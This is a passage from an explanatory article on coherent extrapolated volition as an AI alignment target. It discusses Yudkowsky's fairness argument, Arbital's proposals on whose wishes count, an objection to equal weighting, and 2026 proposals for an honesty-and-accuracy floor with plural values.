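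Different starting points could lead to different final procedures, each of which approves of itself. Yudkowsky is willing to accept this as long as the resulting world is a good place to live. Such dependence on the starting point would be a serious fault in a definition of value because, as Carlsmith argued, an ideal self's approval of its own origins does not give it authority. In a practical proposal, however, the programmers can defend their starting point as fair.

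Yudkowsky's argument for fairness is a thought experiment about al-Qaeda members who are skilled and cautious enough to program a superintelligence. Afraid of making a mistake, they ask what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew in the same position. He would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an. They could more usefully tell him to distrust his present opinions and extrapolate what he and everyone else in the world would want if they knew more. They hope this would lead humanity to Islam and he expects something different, but both can accept the procedure. The two sides agree only on how to look for a shared extrapolated volition, although Leibo and colleagues take them to discover that they have one.

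Arbital compares people who disagree about a moral question, such as caning, to two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither physicist would let the other program his own figure into an AI, and a figure halfway between the two would satisfy neither, but both could accept a machine that worked out the mass from the evidence. The comparison is imperfect because the electron has a mass whatever method the physicists use, whereas there may be no such fact about caning, and the method may decide which side wins.

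People would also have to agree on whose wishes to include. Arbital proposes including everyone now alive, even young children and isolated tribes, because this group is simple and leaves out nobody who could complain. Animals and the dead would count only if extrapolated humans wanted them to. It argues that including animals directly might be a mistake nobody could undo, and that their extrapolated wishes might be very strange.

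In a comment on the article, a reader replies that a rich person could just as well propose weighting people by their present influence, and a parent of many children could propose including future generations. Equal weights would also greatly reduce the power of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs, so they might fight over the AI anyway, which the proposal was supposed to prevent. This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone has reason to accept CEV, although equal weights may still be the fairest choice.

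### Minimum standards and plural aims

Two papers from 2026 keep the idea that an AI should do better than copy people's present wishes, but don't require it to find out what humanity would ultimately want. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with human aspirations instead of human flaws, proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness, on the grounds that almost any set of goals needs these to succeed. Even an AI that extrapolated volition would need to be accurate and competent. People can already check whether an AI is accurate, but nobody can check a claim about humanity's final wishes.

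An AI following CEV would tell a kindly lie if idealized humanity approved of it, whereas an AI following the floor would not lie, whatever anyone's idealized self thought. Above the floor, the AI would respect a plurality of values. *Positive Alignment* (2026) similarly favours having many actors, with different and changing goals, give practical help with human flourishing, and does not assume that flourishing has a single endpoint.

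These proposals avoid most of the four disputes, since a machine can tell the truth without knowing how humanity would vote after growing up farther together. But they also do less to identify moral improvement. In a country that permits caning, an AI could meet every requirement of the floor by telling a headmaster accurately and honestly what the law allows. It could also tell him how little evidence there is that caning works. But if he wants a boy to suffer because he thinks the boy deserves it, the floor offers the AI no further guidance.
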